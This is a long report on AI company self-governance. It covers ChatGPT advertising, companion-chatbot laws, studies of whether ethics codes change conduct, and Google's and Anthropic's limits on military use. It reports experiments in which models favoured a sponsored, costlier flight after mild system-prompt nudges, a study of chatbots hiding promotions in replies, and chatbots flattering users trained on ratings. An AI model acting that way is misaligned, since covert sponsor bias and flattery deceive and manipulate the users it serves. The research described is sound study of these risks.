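A January column on Advisor Perspectives (2026), a financial website, called the pledge on time spent the hardest for OpenAI to keep. The experience of Facebook and Instagram supports that view, but OpenAI's incentive is slightly different. In most ChatGPT campaigns by August, advertisers either paid per click or had the system aim for an outcome, such as a purchase. A five-minute conversation about which mattress to buy may earn OpenAI more than a two-hour one about a break-up, where its policy may not allow advertisements at all. Advertising could therefore push ChatGPT towards shopping more than towards long conversations.

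OpenAI could also keep the promise literally while pursuing a goal that usually increases time spent, such as more daily users. Instagram's goal of more "sessions" usually has the same effect.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check OpenAI's promises about what appears on the screen, but not the ones about training, because only OpenAI can see what happens during it.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? |
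|---|---|
| Advertisements are labelled and separate from answers | Yes, by using the app |
| More expensive plans have no advertisements | Yes, with a paid account |
| No advertisements near sensitive topics | Partly, with many test conversations |
| Advertisements do not influence answers | Partly, by comparing accounts |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | No, without internal records |

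Two studies have examined where ChatGPT's advertisements appear and who sees them, but neither answers the harder question of whether they affect its answers. The marketing software company SE Ranking ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found advertisements on 25.94% of them, some beside unrelated topics (Search Engine Land's *Study*). In what they call the first empirical study of such advertising, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

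Advertisers have limited means of checking how ChatGPT places their advertisements. They choose what to promote, but OpenAI's system writes the queries used to match advertisements. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reports that advertisers cannot see those queries and that OpenAI has no plans to report on individual prompts. This secrecy helps protect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* also forbid advertisers to reverse engineer the system. Outside firms have started to check whether advertisements appear in suitable places, but one such check covers only a handpicked group of advertisers, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*.

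Because users on the free plan can opt out of advertisements, researchers could test OpenAI's promise about answers. They could put the same shopping questions to free accounts with and without advertisements, many times because answers vary, and count how often each group is recommended an advertiser's product. A difference would be strong evidence that OpenAI had broken its promise. Finding no difference would not rule out a subtler influence, because if OpenAI trained the underlying model on data that favoured commercial conversations, both groups would get the same altered answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise advertising and those that shape the model.

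### Would a chatbot follow a sponsor's instructions?

Experiments on other setups suggest that answers would be easy to influence. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models a choice of two flights to recommend, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. The models' instructions gently favoured the sponsor but did not order them to recommend it. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, according to a summary by the marketing company Goodie. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

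A company would have to change very little to produce this effect, since a mild suggestion in the system prompt was enough. These results do not show that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions, which would break its promise. The differences between models suggest that training can make a model more resistant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that users could almost remove the effect in 12 models with a short request for a neutral comparison. But a user who trusts the chatbot has no reason to ask for one.

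In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that worked personalised product promotions into its replies. Participants struggled to notice the promotions and preferred replies that left them unlabelled, but found the practice manipulative once they learned of it. Ratings from users like these would have rewarded hidden advertising, much as thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery.

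US consumer protection law makes OpenAI's promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and OpenAI has publicly denied selling influence over ChatGPT's answers, so doing it secretly could be illegal. Regulators would still need evidence, which would probably have to come from inside the company.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Laws written specifically for chatbots have concentrated on emotional dependence and self-harm. New York and California both have laws in force on companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting human relationship:

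| | New York, since November 2025 | California, since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the user is talking to software | At the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation | Whenever a reasonable person might be misled |
| Self-harm | The operator must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | The operator must have and publish a procedure for preventing harmful content and referring users to crisis services |
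| Extra rules for known minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit material |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. It probably covers ChatGPT, because ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and some people treat it as a friend. New York's definition depends more on what a system is designed to do, so the maker of a general assistant could more easily argue that the law does not apply.

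Both laws add constraints and disclosures but still let companies train on user ratings and set targets for daily use. An early version of the California bill came closer to regulating the system's objective by restricting reward patterns that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The law still requires break reminders, but this changes little for OpenAI, which had already introduced its own.

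Utah has gone further on advertising, but only for chatbots that offer something like therapy. Since May 2025, their operators have had to label any advertisement in a conversation, and they may not use what a person tells the chatbot to choose which products to advertise. ChatGPT's advertising system uses what people say in ordinary conversations for this purpose.

Lawsuits may put more pressure on training. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One was brought in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, then introduced alerts for parents and further training to recognise distress. It had begun some of its safety work before the suit, so the timing does not prove that the suit caused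 these changes. But a company facing damages for what its chatbot told one person has a reason to change how the model answers other people, and having to show a reminder every three hours does not give it that reason.

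## Experiments and audits that test whether voluntary codes change conduct

A developer can build written rules into a chatbot's training, but most ethics codes are written for people and work only if those who read them act differently. Researchers have looked for such changes in behavior by giving a code to software developers, scoring companies against their public promises, and interviewing the employees who have to turn principles into product changes.

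### A test of the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, offers its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it serves that purpose. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked each to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of the code. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

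Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Two scenarios resembled real scandals. In one, the participant could write software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests of its diesel cars. In the other, the participant could copy company data to a personal drive to keep working at home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took code home before joining Uber.

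| Chose the questionable action | Saw the ACM code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating software, students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Cheating software, professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copying data, students | 0 of 29 (0%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Copying data, professionals | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. They also tracked whether the students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's description. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

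The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If professionals were evenly split on a question and the code moved one in ten of them from one answer to the other, the experiment would have had less than a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant effect. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text adds to such a general statement. Participants reported what they would do without facing pressure from a manager or a deadline, and some may have overstated their scruples. A code might also matter more in a real office, where an employee needs grounds for refusing an order.

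The experiment was modelled on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with software developers since, but critics of codes have relied on it heavily. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for example, cites it to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The data support a narrower conclusion, that reading a general code once, shortly before a decision, has no large effect on what people say they would do.

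News stories may change conduct more than codes do. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the difference may arise because students who follow the news are more cautious. It would be worth testing this by having developers read about a company that paid billions because of its software, instead of a list of principles.

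### Codes in other businesses

Research outside software offers more evidence that codes work. McNamara and colleagues list eight earlier studies of simulated decisions in other fields. Six found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two found no significant effect. Those two were the 1998 study of business students and a study of fraudulent financial reporting.

A count of six to two is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a short summary of earlier work rather than a systematic search, and it does not show how large the effects were. Journals also tend to prefer positive results. Where a study compares companies with and without codes, better conduct may be due to managers who were already more scrupulous rather than to the code.

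By contrast, the older study closest to computing found that codes did little to stop information systems employees from misusing computers, for instance by breaking into other systems or writing viruses. An employee's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more.

Differences in enforcement may explain the mixed results. An employer can discipline people who break its code, while the ACM code comes from a society that only 51 of the 105 professionals in the experiment had heard of. If so, a company's code should work best where the company disciplines people who break it.

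### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

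The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
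| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper's abstract gives a score of 17% for protecting them, but its results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which scores zero in the introduction and 100% in the detailed table. On either figure, this commitment had the least public evidence behind it.

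The top score is less impressive than it looks because half of the companies make no models that produce images or audio, and they automatically received all four points for marking such material. Those four points equal Apple's entire score. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, so the automatic points don't fully explain the high score.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies never agreed to publish what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company might guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each security indicator publicly, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

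A point can also be weak evidence of a company's conduct. Meta earned one for protecting children because it had partnered with two child protection organisations. The researchers credited any constructive step, so they awarded the point even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation. The point does not contradict the New Mexico judgment against Meta, because the commitment was vague and did not specify what protecting children required.

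Nobody knows what these companies would have done without the commitments, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise them. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months between signing and scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores partly measure how easy the commitments were for each company to make.

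A better test would score each company's conduct before and after it signed, and compare those scores with the scores of AI companies that never signed. Apple, which joined a year late, could have served as a comparison during that year, but one company is too few to show much.

The commitments also had little to do with the goals of AI systems. None of the 30 indicators concerns the objective a company trains its models to maximise or how much weight it gives to users' ratings, so a company could have scored 100% while training a chatbot to flatter its users.

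One indicator comes close to addressing who sets a product's goals. It measures whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, because they built safety assessments into their launch preparations and let these teams use a full range of tools against malicious users.

### Why ethics staff struggle to change products

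Interviews with ethics staff help explain why so few companies earned it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 such people at eight companies. Both papers describe much the same problem: product teams have numerical targets, and ethics staff usually do not.

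Companies judge a product team by measures such as revenue, monthly users and whether it launches on time. If someone asks the team to delay a launch to prevent a possible harm, everyone can see the delay, but if the harm never happens, it is hard to show that the delay prevented it. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues thought the arguments for ethics work were usually weaker than a claim that a feature will add 20% to the team's main goal by the end of the quarter.

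A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about a summer internship at a company that depended on engagement. To win such an argument there, the student's team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. The student never saw evidence that strong during the internship. The company did not ask for similar proof that engagement was harmless, so it kept its existing goal by default.

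Ethics staff have tried to solve this by producing their own measures, but this doesn't give them the power to make others act on the results. One company added a fairness measure to its A/B testing system so that engineers would see it beside their business measures. An employee told Ahlawat and colleagues that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Acting on a measure is harder than adding it because fixing a problem may mean dropping a feature.

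Another employee joined a major project three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and a formal review before each release, but the guidelines gave the employee a task and no authority over the product.

Frequent reorganisation makes the work harder still. Ethics staff lack formal authority, so they depend on personal relationships with product teams, and they lose these when managers rearrange the teams. The doctoral student had three bosses in three months. Many product managers may not know that ethics staff exist. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

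Ethics staff win some arguments, most often, according to Ahlawat and colleagues, by appealing to legal risk, product quality or a public relations crisis. Appeals to the law work best. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, that "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

In one case that ended in compromise, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive material in a generative AI product. The product team kept the disputed feature, which it expected to sell well, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere. In these accounts, ethics staff can sometimes add a constraint, but the product team keeps its target.

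Some interviewees said that compliance work had displaced projects to explain AI decisions and give users more control, which no law required. A law can therefore strengthen the part of a company's code that it overlaps with and weaken the rest.

Both studies have the usual weaknesses of interviews. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or other worries. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, and people in any department tend to think their department deserves more authority. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders cannot compare an interviewee's account of a company with the promises in that company's code.

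But the internal evidence from Facebook and OpenAI fits the pattern. Staff had already told managers about the problems with reshares on Facebook and flattery in ChatGPT, so a clearer statement of principles would have added little.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics have a harsher explanation for the gap between principles and products: ethics washing, which *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) defines as using ethical language to deflect criticism without substantive change. On this view, a company publishes principles because doing so is cheaper than changing its products and may persuade legislators that no law is necessary. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) quotes a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group, that such guidelines often amount to a "trust us" form of corporate self-governance.

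The interviews support part of this charge. A company that wanted only the appearance of ethics would do much of what the interviewees described, including hiring experts and denying them authority. However, a company could do the same without trying to deceive anyone. Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work "decoupling". Executives may sincerely want both fair products and every launch on time, and staff will follow whichever wish affects their pay and promotion. Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation, because some ethics staff do get products changed.

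The remedy depends on whether executives are sincere. If they are not, outsiders will have to force them to act. If they are sincere but reward the wrong things, they could make a fairness or safety measure one of the company's main targets, which one interviewee who worked on trust and safety thought "would have just changed everything". A company that refused to try this even where the cost was small would be harder to defend against the charge of ethics washing.

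In the 2019 paper *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, such as doing good and avoiding harm, but lack the institutions that support them in medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them specific duties. Their profession has had a long time to work out what its norms require in practice, and doctors who violate them can lose the right to practise. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with their users', and no professional body can stop them from working. Wide agreement among companies on principles may also conceal disputes about what a word such as "fairness" requires.

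Engineers run into that last problem when they try to apply a principle. Ali and colleagues report that engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score, such as 80% or 85%, they needed to reach. Often neither the law nor the company had specified one.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

A drug company offers a favourable test of Mittelstadt's argument because it already has many of the practices that AI companies lack, such as formal safety and quality procedures. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi followed AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit against its own AI principles. They attended meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, though the researchers describe their work as academically independent.

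AstraZeneca's board published the principles in November 2020. The company took more than six months to write them and another year to spread them through the business. It produced a compliance document and a detailed guide for staff, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and hired an outside firm to carry out the audit in late 2021. Even then, people in some parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document.

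Managers also disagreed about which systems the principles covered. One insisted that their department had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis using standard statistical techniques. AstraZeneca responded by listing examples. The principles covered an automated statistical test that assigned patients to different groups in a clinical trial, but not an ordinary test in a data analysis. Using examples was a sensible way to avoid arguing over definitions, and it fits the purpose of the principles, since patients care about how a calculation affects them.

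The audit had two large gaps. AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to choose which projects to examine closely, and a department could have offered its best ones. The auditors also examined procedures and people without testing any individual system. They could tell whether a team had followed the company's process for fairness, but not whether its software treated patients fairly. An audit of this kind would probably have missed the racial bias in the algorithm that ranked patients by cost.

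Systems bought from other companies were even harder to examine because neither AstraZeneca nor its auditors could fully see how the suppliers had trained them.

The study contains some evidence of influence. One employee said that working with the ethics team had raised new points to consider in developing an AI system. Mökander and Floridi also found that communication about AI governance worked best when senior executives supported it and it clearly related to people's daily tasks. But they report no case in which the principles led AstraZeneca to change what a system optimises.

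Weak audits like AstraZeneca's are common. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that such audits tend to lack measures of success and external reporting. Blasco-Arcas and Lee (2026), in *Sceptical by design*, write that 75% of organisations have policies on using AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse.

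The Institute of Business Ethics and the firm Acteon found a similar lack of information when they interviewed senior leaders about generative AI. According to Cambridge Network's *New research*, a summary of the 2026 study, leaders struggled to see how individual employees used AI, and some admitted they had no clear way to verify it. Some also described workplaces where adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. A company that cannot see how its employees use AI cannot know whether its code is working, though its executives may honestly believe it is.

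### The best case for codes

This evidence does not show that codes are useless, and they may help in several ways that do not depend on persuading their readers.

Companies can adopt a code before legislators agree on a law. The signers of the White House commitments promised to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained. This is a modest advantage, since no one was monitoring whether the companies kept them. AstraZeneca's experience also suggests that companies take longer to apply codes than to write them.

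A voluntary code can help legislators by letting companies try different ways of meeting a promise, so that a later law can adopt the one that works. Protecting model weights, for example, was one of the 2023 commitments and later appeared in an international code of conduct and in US government guidance. But a code can also delay a law by giving the impression that companies have already dealt with the problem. There is no good evidence on whether codes more often help or delay legislation.

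Codes can also cover conduct that laws don't regulate. Mökander and Floridi note that most AI systems fall outside the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, so they aren't subject to its strictest requirements. For those systems, a company's own rules may be the only ones written specifically for AI.

Public promises also give outsiders a standard for judging companies. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because those companies had made promises. They recommend that future commitments include a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it. They also suggest fitting promises to each company's business, as the White House did in 2024 when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to combat sexual abuse images. A company is more likely to be seen breaking a precise promise, which may be why so many promises are vague.

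Finally, a code can help an employee who already wants to refuse, by letting them cite the company's own rule instead of a personal opinion. The ACM experiment could not detect this benefit because nobody in it had to refuse a manager. Volkswagen's engineers objected internally to the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. A written rule might have strengthened their objection, but they would also have needed protection from retaliation. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had started a company's AI ethics work and then left, expecting to have to blow the whistle if a launch went wrong, with no protection for whistleblowers that they could see.

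## Google and Anthropic: company limits on military use

Google's and Anthropic's dealings with the US military are a harder test of company promises than average scores, which don't show what a company will do when a large customer wants a promise dropped. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, and withdrew the promise in 2025. Anthropic refused in 2026 to let the military use its models for two purposes, and the government tried to cut it off from federal work. Both limits ruled out certain uses but did not change what the companies trained their models to do.

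### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to use machine learning to pick out vehicles and people in drone footage, which analysts would otherwise have to do by eye. Google supplied some of the technology. After its role became public in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. In June 2018 it told staff that it would not renew the contract.

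Days later, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

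Leaving Maven cost Google little at first. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, though internal emails that reached the press showed employees hoping it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. That October, Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Google might not have won the contract anyway, so its principles may have cost it nothing in this case.

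Google accepted other military work under the same principles. In 2020 it took on contracts to secure the Pentagon's cloud systems, help the Navy spot corrosion on ships and help military doctors detect cancer. In 2022 it became one of four companies sharing a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. None of this was obviously weapons work, but a cloud service can store target lists as well as payrolls. Google alone judged whether a contract complied with its pledge.

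Google employees gradually lost influence over those judgements. When some held sit-ins in April 2024 against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, the company dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract.

### How Google dropped the pledge

In February 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with a version that had no list of forbidden applications. Demis Hassabis, head of the Google DeepMind AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wanted companies and governments with shared values to cooperate on aims including national security. The new version promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

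Google's old principles already allowed most defence work, so these reasons explain why it wanted more of that work better than they explain why it dropped the pledge on weapons. Competition probably mattered too. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to US defence agencies that November, so by 2025 Google was giving up business that its rivals would take.

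Google's military business then grew quickly. In July 2025 it was one of four AI companies to win Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI platform that ran on Google's Gemini model. The platform's daily users grew from 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

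Some staff still objected. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June 2026. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, tried to stop the classified deal from inside the company. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* says that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, that Google then quietly signed, and that Hassabis maintained Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That may be literally true of the 2025 version, which contains no pledge on weapons that the deal could break.

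### Anthropic's two refusals

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company later built a version for them called Claude Gov. Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work, but it set limits through a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept as part of their contract.

Anthropic's policy for military work was already looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years without treating them as a security risk, according to the undisputed facts set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary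 Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025, while discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace the limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive defended the two prohibitions on different grounds. He argued that current AI is too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance was based on values. The government can legally buy records of Americans'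 movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, and pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening to treat Claude as both dangerous and essential.

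On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The contractor ban put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than its Pentagon agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though it had a reason to estimate high because it was asking a court for protection. Even so, it kept the two limits when it had good reason to expect a large loss, which is good evidence that its code influenced the decision. It may also have hoped that a reputation for keeping its word would attract staff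 and customers.

### What rivals accepted

Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won business Anthropic had lost, and his memo is not conclusive evidence of what OpenAI's safeguards can do.

Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reports that Google's classified deal with the Pentagon allows lawful military uses of Gemini but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused almost exactly the same uses. The full terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google has the right to enforce the exclusions or whether they only record what the Pentagon says it does not intend to do.

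Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson, Sean Parnell, who said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who should have the power to forbid these uses.

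### The argument that elected officials should decide

The government argues that a private company should not restrict what the law allows the armed forces to do. Voters choose the president and Congress, and courts can review what officials do, but Amodei is unelected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Commanders also need to know before an operation that a tool will be available. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its limits, but that officers would have had to call it in real time to request one.

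This argument is strongest against the limit on surveillance, because Anthropic has no special expertise in how a democracy should balance privacy and security, and Congress can change the law on buying personal data if it is too weak. The argument is weaker against the limit on autonomous weapons, which rests partly on Anthropic's knowledge of how often its models make mistakes, because an officer can legally use a tool for a job it does badly.

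The "lawful" standard is also not fully independent of the government, because in classified work government lawyers usually decide what the law permits. The public may not learn their reasoning for years. Someone who distrusts that process has a reason to want a second limit, even one set by a company.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. The government's argument justifies taking that offer, because officials can decide which contract terms to accept. It does not justify the part of Hegseth's order that forbade Pentagon suppliers from using Claude for unrelated work, such as a boot maker writing its advertisements.

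### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

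| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Times Claude had refused government requests | An incident at a health agency that was using the commercial version | Evidence that Claude might not perform when needed |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
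| Outcome | Government's measures unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

The judges disagreed partly because the legal definitions differ. An American company that negotiates openly clearly counts as a person but is hard to describe as an adversary. The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges stressed how unpredictable AI is, and one of them, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. An objection based on unpredictability alone would therefore apply equally to Gemini and ChatGPT.

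Lin's finding of retaliation relies heavily on the government's conduct. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Other parts of the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for cybersecurity. Officials who feared sabotage probably would not have done either. The D.C. Circuit's best reply is that Anthropic built some restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon did not have to wait for one to cause a failure in wartime.

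The exclusion remains in force for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

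The status of Anthropic's contracts is less clear. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that the Pentagon cancelled them, but government lawyers were still arguing in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Two rival models joined GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Less than two weeks later, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Neither court ordered the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic, so the company might not regain the Pentagon as a customer even if it wins both cases completely.

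### A limit that its author cannot check

Even while the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits, Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was obeying them. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company cannot change it, turn it off or see what users type. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

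Other companies continued Project Maven after Google left, and by 2026 Palantir was supplying the project's software. The Next Web reported in June that Maven had been running Claude. An American strike during the 2026 war with Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on strikes, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that one. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

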